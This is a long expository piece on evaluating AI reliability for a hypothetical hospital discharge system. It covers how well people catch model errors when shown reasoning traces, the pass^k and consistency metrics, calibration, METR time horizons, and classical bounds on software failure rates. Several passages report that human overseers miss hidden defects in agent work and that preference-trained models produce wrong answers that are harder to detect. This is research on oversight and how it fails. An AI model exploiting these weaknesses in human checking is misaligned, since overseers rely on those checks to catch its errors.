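An explanation can improve a reader's judgement only if it adds something the reader could not work out alone. Zhu and colleagues gave 19 undergraduates a set of competition mathematics problems with a model's answers, some with the model's justification and some without. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference of about four judgements in 152. Three language models that judged the same material without reasoning first were right 55% of the time when given only the answer and 85% of the time when also given the justification.

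The exam experiment shows a similar pattern. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. These subgroups are small, so the drop could be due to chance. A doctor judging a discharge has probably seen many similar patients, so may be closer to the undergraduates than to someone facing an unfamiliar exam problem. The hospital shouldn't assume that a trace will help its doctors as much as it helped people who had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

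### The formats people prefer

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format of the reasoning affects how well people catch errors. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems with its reasoning in six formats, and kept the 27 problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted a single error, such as a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning traces. Fifty people recruited through university classes looked for the faulty step. The researchers counted how often participants found it and how often they reported an error in a sound trace.

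| Format | Overall preference | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no step-by-step prompt | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, filled in | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

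The most popular format was the plan followed by its execution, but people located far fewer errors in it than in plain step-by-step reasoning and raised more than twice as many false alarms. Participants had most often named the series of smaller questions as the format that made errors easiest to locate. They located almost as many errors in it as in plain reasoning, but raised more false alarms than with any other format.

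These figures show a gap between preference and performance, but they come from few people. The plan won by 13 votes to 11. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, so a format's two error rates together come from at most 50 judgements. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two of the formats (the smaller questions and the template).

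If doctors raised false alarms on 7.7% of the hospital's 19,800 sound outputs, they would send about 1,520 patients for an unnecessary second examination each year. At 20.8%, they would send about 4,120. A supplier who chooses a layout by asking doctors which one they like could therefore add thousands of examinations without helping them catch more errors.

People also find planted mistakes more easily than omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people checked flawed reasoning chains and found omissions the hardest flaws to detect. Those who agreed with the model and trusted it more also detected fewer errors. Omissions were also common in the traces that Richards and colleagues read. A doctor can check the temperature in a trace against the thermometer, but if the trace omits the patient's raised pulse, nothing in it will prompt the doctor to check the pulse.

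### When explanations do reduce false acceptance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports more encouraging results. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers on harder mazes, but made little difference on easy ones. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for being right.

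Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by saying that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits. A person can solve the task alone, check the system's explanation, or accept the output with no effort. People accept fewer wrong outputs when checking the explanation takes much less effort than solving the task. They argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking and solving took about the same effort. For example, reading an explanation of an answer about a passage can be as much work as reading the passage.

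Mazes suit explanations unusually well because finding a way out of a large maze is hard, but anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. The check requires no expertise and no information beyond what is on the screen. But on the exam problems, a participant who couldn't solve an integral probably couldn't verify each line of someone else's solution either. The competition problems also differed from the mazes, since the students could already judge most answers without help.

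Ease of checking could also explain the earlier finding that saliency maps helped radiologists, who could look at the highlighted part of the image and judge it for themselves. At the hospital, a doctor can check a trace that reads "temperature 36.8, last blood test normal" in a few seconds by looking up the two facts, but would have to examine the patient again to check one that reads "the overall picture does not suggest infection". The hospital should prefer the first kind and ask the supplier to link each reading to its place in the record.

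Making people think harder is not enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they see the explanation. People accepted fewer wrong outputs but also fewer right ones, and ended up no more accurate than those who had no AI. This is a reason to be cautious about making doctors record their own judgement first. The hospital would need to measure how often doctors accept right outputs as well as wrong ones to know whether the rule had made them more discerning or only more reluctant to agree.

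### The filter applied to 20,000 patients

Suppose the hospital's language model is 99% reliable, so 200 of its 20,000 outputs a year are wrong. Suppose also that a doctor reviews every output and judges them as accurately as the participants in the exam experiment did. Those participants were high-school graduates judging mathematics and science, so the results below are an illustration rather than a forecast. The last column shows how many errors the hospital would catch if it chose the same number of outputs at random and re-examined those patients.

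| What the doctor sees | Wrong outputs caught, of 200 | Right outputs rejected, of 19,800 | Errors caught by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 93 | 7,740 | 78 |
| Reasoning trace | 90 | 4,750 | 48 |
| Arguments for and against | 106 | 6,400 | 65 |

With the trace, the doctor catches 45% of the 200 wrong outputs and rejects 24% of the 19,800 right ones, so about one rejection in 54 is a real error. The doctor catches nearly twice as many errors this way as they would by rejecting the same number of outputs at random. With the answer alone, the doctor catches about as many errors but rejects roughly 3,000 more right outputs. The trace is useful because it reduces unnecessary examinations, but about 110 wrong outputs still get through.

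Reliability rises from 99% to about 99.3% among the outputs that the doctor accepts after reading the trace. Even if a second examination settled every rejected case correctly, the hospital would still make about 110 wrong discharges a year among its 20,000 patients. That is a reliability of 99.45%, well short of the 99.95% the hospital needs to limit permanent harm to one patient a year.

At forty minutes each, the 4,840 second examinations take nearly nine hours a day, on top of the nine hours a day that the doctors spend reading traces. If the doctors judged from the answer alone, second examinations would take about fourteen hours a day, but there would be little to read. Reading the traces therefore takes more time than it saves, unless a doctor spends several minutes on an answer that comes without one.

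Systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. A hospital comparing two suppliers' systems on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

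### When errors are rare

Palod and colleagues made half the answers in the exam experiment wrong. If the model had been nearly perfect, people could have accepted every answer and almost always been right, so the experiment would have revealed little about how they judge. But people who keep seeing doubtful answers have reason to stay suspicious. A doctor who reviewed all 55 cases a day would see a wrong output about once every two days at 99% reliability, and about once every 18 days at 99.9%.

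*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human attention which found that people watching for a rare signal detect it less well as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. The cost-benefit account from the maze studies also suggests that if 999 checks in 1,000 find nothing, accepting the next output without reading the trace will seem a sensible use of time. Both acceptance rates would then rise, so the hospital would have fewer unnecessary examinations than the table predicts but would also catch fewer errors.

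Suspicion may fade very quickly after a visible failure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI agent that sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which appears to describe the same experiment, attributes the misses to generic checks that were not designed to expose a particular fault.

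A system's errors may also become harder to catch as it improves. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to give justifications that were less useful for separating right answers from wrong, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. They saw something similar in one model after its developers trained it on people's preferences between responses. Among wrong arithmetic answers that had looked right without a justification, raters who saw one caught 72% before this training and 60% after it. The raters in these comparisons were language models, whose judgements agreed only moderately with the students', so doctors might respond differently. But a better system probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a false acceptance rate measured on a weak model may underestimate the rate for a strong one.

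The hospital can measure its own doctors' rates by slipping known wrong outputs into routine cases, with a safeguard that stops anyone from acting on them. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the false acceptance rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The planted errors should be rare enough that doctors don't start to expect them, and they should resemble mistakes the system has made, including traces that leave out an important reading. The hospital also needs to count how often the same doctors reject outputs that turn out to be correct, because warning them about planted errors could make them reject more outputs, whether right or wrong.

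## Measuring a system over repeated runs and changed conditions

Suppose the hospital runs its language model once on each of 1,000 old records and gets 10 wrong answers. The next day it runs the same records again and gets 10 wrong answers, all for patients whose answers were right the first time. Accuracy was 99% both times, but the answers for 20 patients changed. The hospital could not have learned this from one run, nor could it have learned what happens when a nurse words the notes differently or a software update renames a field in the patient's record.

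Repeated runs differ because a language model usually chooses each token partly at random. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero removes this randomness, but Rabanser and colleagues explain that answers can still vary, for example because a busy server batches requests differently, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Pan and colleagues call the average success rate on its own the least informative kind of evidence, partly because it doesn't show whether failures are related or how serious they are.

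### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures of repeated runs have similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Researchers use pass@k for tasks such as writing code, where automatic tests can identify the attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time.

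If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester works these out for each task and averages over the tasks. Suppose ten kinds of task come up equally often. A steady system always gets nine right and the tenth wrong. An erratic system gets each of the ten right with probability 0.9. Both are 90% accurate. The steady system's pass^8 is 1 for nine tasks and 0 for the tenth, which averages 0.90. The erratic system's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, for every task.

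If the tasks were ten equally common kinds of patient, each system would make about 2,000 errors in the hospital's 20,000 decisions a year, so both would be 90% reliable. Their results would differ if the hospital assessed every patient eight times in a day and sent a patient home after the first "home" decision. The steady system would wrongly send home 10% of the patients who should stay, while the erratic system would wrongly send home 57%.

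The steady system's failures are easier to manage once found, because the hospital can send every patient of the tenth kind to a doctor. But running the system again won't expose them, because it gives the same answers every time. A second run often exposes the erratic system's errors by giving a different answer, but those errors can affect any kind of patient.

A tester has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. Suppose the model succeeds on 6 of 8 runs of one patient's record. The 8 runs form 28 pairs, and both runs succeed in 15 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. Squaring 6 ÷ 8 gives 56%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average, because it treats a run paired with itself as two separate attempts.

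Working from the overall average is a bigger mistake, because raising 90% to the eighth power gives 0.43 for the steady system too, when the right figure is 0.90. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power k, and is higher whenever some tasks are harder than others. A large gap between the two therefore suggests that failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

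The estimates also assume that each run starts afresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this holds only if earlier runs leave everything outside the model unchanged. If the hospital's model writes "low risk" in a patient's record on the first run and reads it on the second, the agreement between the two runs is very weak evidence of reliability, so the tester has to restore the record before each run.

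### Repeated runs of current models

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of financial auditing tasks, reports eight runs per task for several of the newest models. The last column below shows what pass^8 would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Pass^8 | Pass^8 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
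| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | less than 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.18 | less than 0.001 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the best record, but it passed only 44% of the tasks on all eight runs. It failed 13% every time and gave mixed results on the other 43%, which puts it somewhere between the steady system and the erratic one. The last two models in the table come closest to that contrast. They did about equally well on a single attempt, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of the tasks on all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed almost none that consistently.

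*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, and second on pass^20, with 46.89%. These pass^20 figures are somewhat too high, because the paper uses the shortcut described above. A task that a model passed 19 times out of 20 adds 0.36 (0.95^20) to the total instead of nothing.

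Which OpenAI model is more consistent depends on the benchmark. On the auditing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had more tasks that it passed every time than GPT-6 Astra did, but on the business tasks its pass^20 was 22.00%, less than half of Astra's. Pan and colleagues warn that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty levels and the judge. The hospital can't treat a model's consistency on audits or refunds as evidence of its consistency on patients.

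### A score for consistency alone

Pass^k mixes two things, since a system can have a low score because it is erratic or because it is usually wrong. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score for consistency by itself. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed (p), and compute

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task adds 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

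| Measure | Steady system | Erratic system | System that is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pass@8 | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0 |
| Pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from the success rate, so the system that is always wrong gets a perfect score. Under the definition applied to the hospital, that system's reliability is 0. They argue in an appendix that the classical definition does not yet fit AI agents, because an agent that browses the open web has no known range of cases. The hospital knows the range of its patients, so it can estimate the single probability and use the consistency score to learn what kind of errors its system makes.

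Running a system only a few times makes it look steadier than it is, because the runs often agree by luck. With five runs per task, the erratic system would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and a system that tossed a coin would score 0.20 instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same kinds of action on each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its cost and running time vary. An agent that checks the blood test first on Monday and last on Tuesday may reach the same correct answer both times, but a reviewer who expects one procedure will find its logs harder to follow. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want variety. A tool for generating ideas, for example, would work poorly if it gave the same ideas every time.

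### Faults, new formats and rewording

For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under changed conditions by the success rate under normal ones, and cap the result at 1. They change three things:

- In the fault test, each call the agent makes to outside software has a 20% chance of going wrong. Most of the faults are timeouts, error messages, rate limits and failed connections, and the agent may recover by trying again.
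- In the environment test, the information is the same but its format differs. A field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
- In the rewording test, another language model, GPT-4o, writes five versions of each request with the typing errors and abbreviations of a hurried user.

The hospital could run all three by making the laboratory system time out, changing the date format and rewriting the nurses' notes. If rewriting the notes lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, robustness would be 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98, even though wrong discharges would triple from 200 to 600 a year. For a system that is usually right, the ratio of the error rates is far more informative than the ratio of the accuracies.

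A rewording test also works only if the new version means the same as the old one. In one of the paper's examples, from a stronger setting than the main results use, a passenger's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me---three total". Booking them as hand luggage would be a mistake under the original request, but not clearly under the new one. A doctor should check at least a sample of the rewritten notes before the hospital counts a changed answer as a failure.

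### Confidence that matches the results

A system that fails on 1% of patients would be much safer if it could flag the cases it was likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues ask each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finishes a task, because customers often have no access to the internal probabilities of the most advanced models.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The tester groups the outputs by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model gives 95% confidence for its predictions on 1,000 patients and 900 of those predictions are correct, the model is overconfident by 5 percentage points in that group.

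Discrimination is how often a right output gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. It is the same calculation as the AUC of the pneumonia models. A model that rated every output 99% and was right 99% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would not help the doctor choose which of the day's 55 patients to examine again. A model that rated every right output 70% and every wrong one 60% would be badly calibrated, but the doctor could find every error by examining the patients rated 60% again.

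A third measure, the Brier score, combines the two. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1 so that higher is better. This score depends on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. A model that is right 99% of the time and always has 99% confidence scores 0.99, while one that is right 60% of the time and always has 60% confidence scores 0.76. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have the same confidence in their wrong outputs as in their right ones. The Brier score makes up a third of the paper's overall reliability score, so some of any rise in the overall score may come from higher accuracy.

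### How bad the failures are

The last pair of measures covers broken rules, such as opening a customer's account without checking who is asking. A language model reads the record of each task, lists the violations, and grades them as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The hospital's model could break a rule without making an error, for instance by discharging the right patient before anyone had confirmed the patient's identity. A count of wrong discharges would not include such cases.

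An average safety score can hide the most serious failures. If a system broke a minor rule in 2% of the hospital's cases, it would commit 400 violations a year and have a safety score of 0.995. If it broke a serious rule in 0.5% of cases, it would commit 100 violations a year and have the same score, because the score depends on frequency multiplied by severity. Pan and colleagues use the same product, and note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat any decline in it as a problem in itself. The hospital should also list each serious violation.

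### What improved over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Each agent did every task five times and then again with the rewordings, faults and changed formats.

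| Measure | Result over 24 months of model releases |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Low throughout, with no dependable improvement |
| Consistency of actions | Agents choose similar actions on each run but vary their order |
| Robustness to faults and new formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | Varies widely, with modest gains in the latest models |
| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models, especially Anthropic's |
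| Discrimination | Generally better on *τ-bench*, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Rule violations | Much rarer in the most recent models |

Accuracy rose steadily over the same period, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. The paper suggests that consistent behaviour is easier in the airline tasks, where the agent has a fixed set of tools, than on the open web. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

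The appendix qualifies the good news about confidence. One caption describes all the agents as severely overconfident on *τ-bench*, with only modest improvement in newer Claude models. Another chart shows that for most models on *τ-bench*, dropping the tasks the agent was least confident about improved accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A hospital that planned to let a model refer its doubtful cases to a doctor would have to test that approach on its own patients.

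Errors in the benchmark also affected the results. *τ-bench* originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy and calibration improved, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. The hospital's old records will also contain some wrong outcomes, and a doctor should review them before anyone attributes errors to the model.

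The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It covers two benchmarks and uses one set of supporting software for each, and other software might give different results. A language model judged the violations. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The airline test has so few tasks that each is worth almost 4 percentage points. The study also predates models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, though the results on auditing and business tasks suggest that the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time remains.

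### Whether capability makes these measures redundant

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may fail on a fixed group of tasks that its users can identify and keep away from it, while the other may fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues accept that making models more capable would be enough if it made them always right, since such a model would also be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence every time. But they reply that current agents are nowhere near that point, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

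The reply is right about today's agents, but the objection gets stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. The consistency score is lowest when errors are spread evenly over all the tasks, as they are for the erratic system. A system that is right 90% of the time therefore can't score below 0.64, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can't score below 0.996. The score would provide almost no information about a model as accurate as the hospital's sealed one.

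Repeating the runs would still be useful. If the sealed model's 20 errors a year all fell on the same kind of patient, the hospital would want to know, and it could find out by rerunning the wrongly discharged patients' records and reading the answers. Robustness is also distinct from capability if "capability" means accuracy on a benchmark, because a model can do well on tidy questions and badly on a tired nurse's notes. If "capability" means the success rate on the patients and notes the hospital will actually have, that rate already includes any loss of accuracy on untidy notes. Tests in changed conditions are then a way to estimate the rate before those conditions occur.

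How much a system's reliability matters depends on whether a person checks its output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programmers widely use coding assistants despite their inconsistency, because a person reads the code before it runs. An agent that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but would be unacceptable if nobody checked its work.

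### The same model at a stricter success rate

METR publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Most of the tasks involve software, and the model attempts each task six times.

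A forum post by tdko gives METR's original time horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Raising the required success rate therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of about 5.5.

A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR says that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If a user could tell which third a task belonged to, GPT-5 would be dependable for some tasks of that length. The discrimination results above suggest that the model itself may not be much help in telling them apart.

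These horizon estimates are imprecise, especially for newer models. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after increasing the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a 50% horizon of three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

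In November 2026, METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press coverage of the update, summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Deciding whether a patient can safely go home also takes judgement, and it may be days before anyone knows if the decision was right, so progress on software tasks is weak evidence of how well a model would make that decision.

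Results from real work support this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines data that OpenAI released about its own research tasks and finds that the 80% horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. OpenAI's internal work may not be typical, but it is closer to ordinary use than a benchmark is.

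Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not measure reliable performance, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly. Both can be right, since two horizons can grow equally fast and stay far apart. If both double every four months and the 80% horizon stays 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length about ten months later.

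METR's formula gives an idea of how much further the horizon would fall. METR (2026) models it, for a required success rate p, as

horizon at p = 50% horizon × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1/β)

where β describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two original figures imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve its horizon would be a little under 4 minutes at 95% success and about half a minute at 99%. This is an extrapolation well beyond the data, from figures that METR published before it corrected an error in its method in March 2026.

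METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which good human timings are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because at 99% success, one faulty answer key in a hundred tasks would cause as many apparent failures as the model's own errors. The hospital wants 99.95% success, where real errors are twenty times rarer.

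## Estimating the failure rate of a system that rarely fails

If the hospital tests a very good system, it may find no errors even though the error rate isn't zero. A system that wrongly sends home one patient in 20,000 has about a 95% chance of handling 1,000 cases without an error. But a long enough run of correct outputs limits how high the error rate is likely to be.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system makes an error with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the error rate at which a run this long would happen only 5% of the time, the tester solves

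(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A tester who draws n independent cases from the operating conditions and sees no errors can say with 95% confidence that the system's error rate p is below about 3/n. The 95% means that a system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing this test.

To show that a system makes at most 1 error in 20,000 decisions, the hospital needs about 60,000 error-free cases, or three years of patients. For errors that treatment can undo, the limit is looser, at 1 in 2,000, and showing that the system meets it takes about 6,000 error-free cases, or less than four months of patients.

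Even a system that meets the limit will probably fail this test. A system that makes 1 error in 20,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing, and one with a third of that error rate has a 37% chance. To be 95% sure of passing, a system would need an error rate of about 1 in 1.2 million. The hospital could plan a test that allows one error, but that would take about 95,000 cases.

### A billion hours without a catastrophe

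The best-known target of this kind comes from civil aviation, where equipment should cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this target is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that a system meets the target would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

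Running many copies at once would shorten the test, but not by enough. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years. One failure is poor evidence of the rate. They calculated that three would be enough to tell such a system from one that fails ten times as often, but waiting for three would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies, and few test budgets allow more than ten copies.

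Butler and Finelli ask whether testers could instead extrapolate from the debugging record. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a trend to the failure rate as programmers remove faults. In one experiment, removing faults cut a program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after its programmers removed 23 faults, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

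A program may contain many faults that each rarely cause an error. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of these faults hardly changes the failure rate.

Testing would take the hospital less time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of 1.14 million years. At that speed, the hospital could run 60,000 old records in under two hours. But it would need to know which of those patients should have stayed, and the old records may be misleading about that, as they were about the pneumonia patients with asthma.

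### Predicting the next error-free period

The 3/n bound doesn't directly give the chance that the system will get through the next year without an error. To estimate that chance, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which a probability is an observer's degree of belief and changes with the evidence.

Their simplest observer starts by giving every possible failure rate λ the same weight. If the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the weight on each rate shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over the remaining weights gives

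chance of no failure in the next t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the answer is one half, so a system that has run for any length of time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running that long again. After 60,000 error-free cases, the hospital could expect a 75% chance of no errors in the next year (60,000 ÷ 80,000), a 50% chance over the next three years, and a 23% chance over the next ten.

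For this observer, 60,000 error-free cases also make it 95% probable that the error rate is below 1 in 20,000, so the two methods agree. They can differ for an observer who starts with strong beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours after watching it run for only a thousand. This person can reach that conclusion only if they believed before the test that the chance was about 46%. The test barely changed that belief, so the belief needs evidence of its own.

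Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit this argument 20 years after first submitting it and find its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more depended on whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results could be trusted. They also correct readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required.

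### The protection software at Sizewell B

Regulators worked with a more modest target at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, runs on about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to be shut down.

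The assessors had records of how the software was developed, extensive tests, and the largest code analysis yet attempted with the Malpas tool. The analysis failed on some of the more complex code, and the tests did not represent the demands the reactor would make. The consensus was that this evidence supported a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, but not 1 in 10,000. The engineers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

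According to Littlewood, supporting a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence from testing alone would take about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 46,000. (At 99% confidence, the 3 in the 3/n rule becomes 4.6.) Testers ran statistical tests of this kind on the Sizewell software, but only after the regulator had licensed it.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands can be acceptable for a reactor's protection system because the reactor seldom needs it. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) use the example of two demands a year for 30 years. At that failure rate, the system has a 94% chance of handling all 60 demands correctly. The hospital makes 60 decisions in little more than a day, so the same rate would lead to 20 wrong discharges a year.

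### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n bound assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble actual use, that the tester notices every error, and that the system stays the same. All of these assumptions could easily be false at the hospital.

**Dependent cases.** Suppose the 60,000 error-free cases are three visits each by 20,000 people with long-term conditions, and the model gets a person's three visits either all right or all wrong. The hospital then has only 20,000 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,700.

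Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how misleading a run of passed tests can be when the tests are not independent. They measure the dependence between successive tests by the probability that one failure is followed by another. If this probability is 1, every test repeats the result of the first. Software that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, because it only has to pass the first.

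They then consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are positively linked, and calculate the lowest confidence in the software that fits the assessor's beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because linked tests eventually explain the long run of successes better than a low failure rate does. This is a worst case, and an assessor who rules out positive links avoids it. It is still a good reason to check that a long test contains many different cases before counting them.

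A perfect record on 60,000 patients under 70 provides no bound on the failure rate for the fifth of patients who are older. To show a rate of 1 in 20,000 for the older group, the hospital would need 60,000 older patients, which would take 15 years at 4,000 a year. Littlewood notes that nobody can reliably convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

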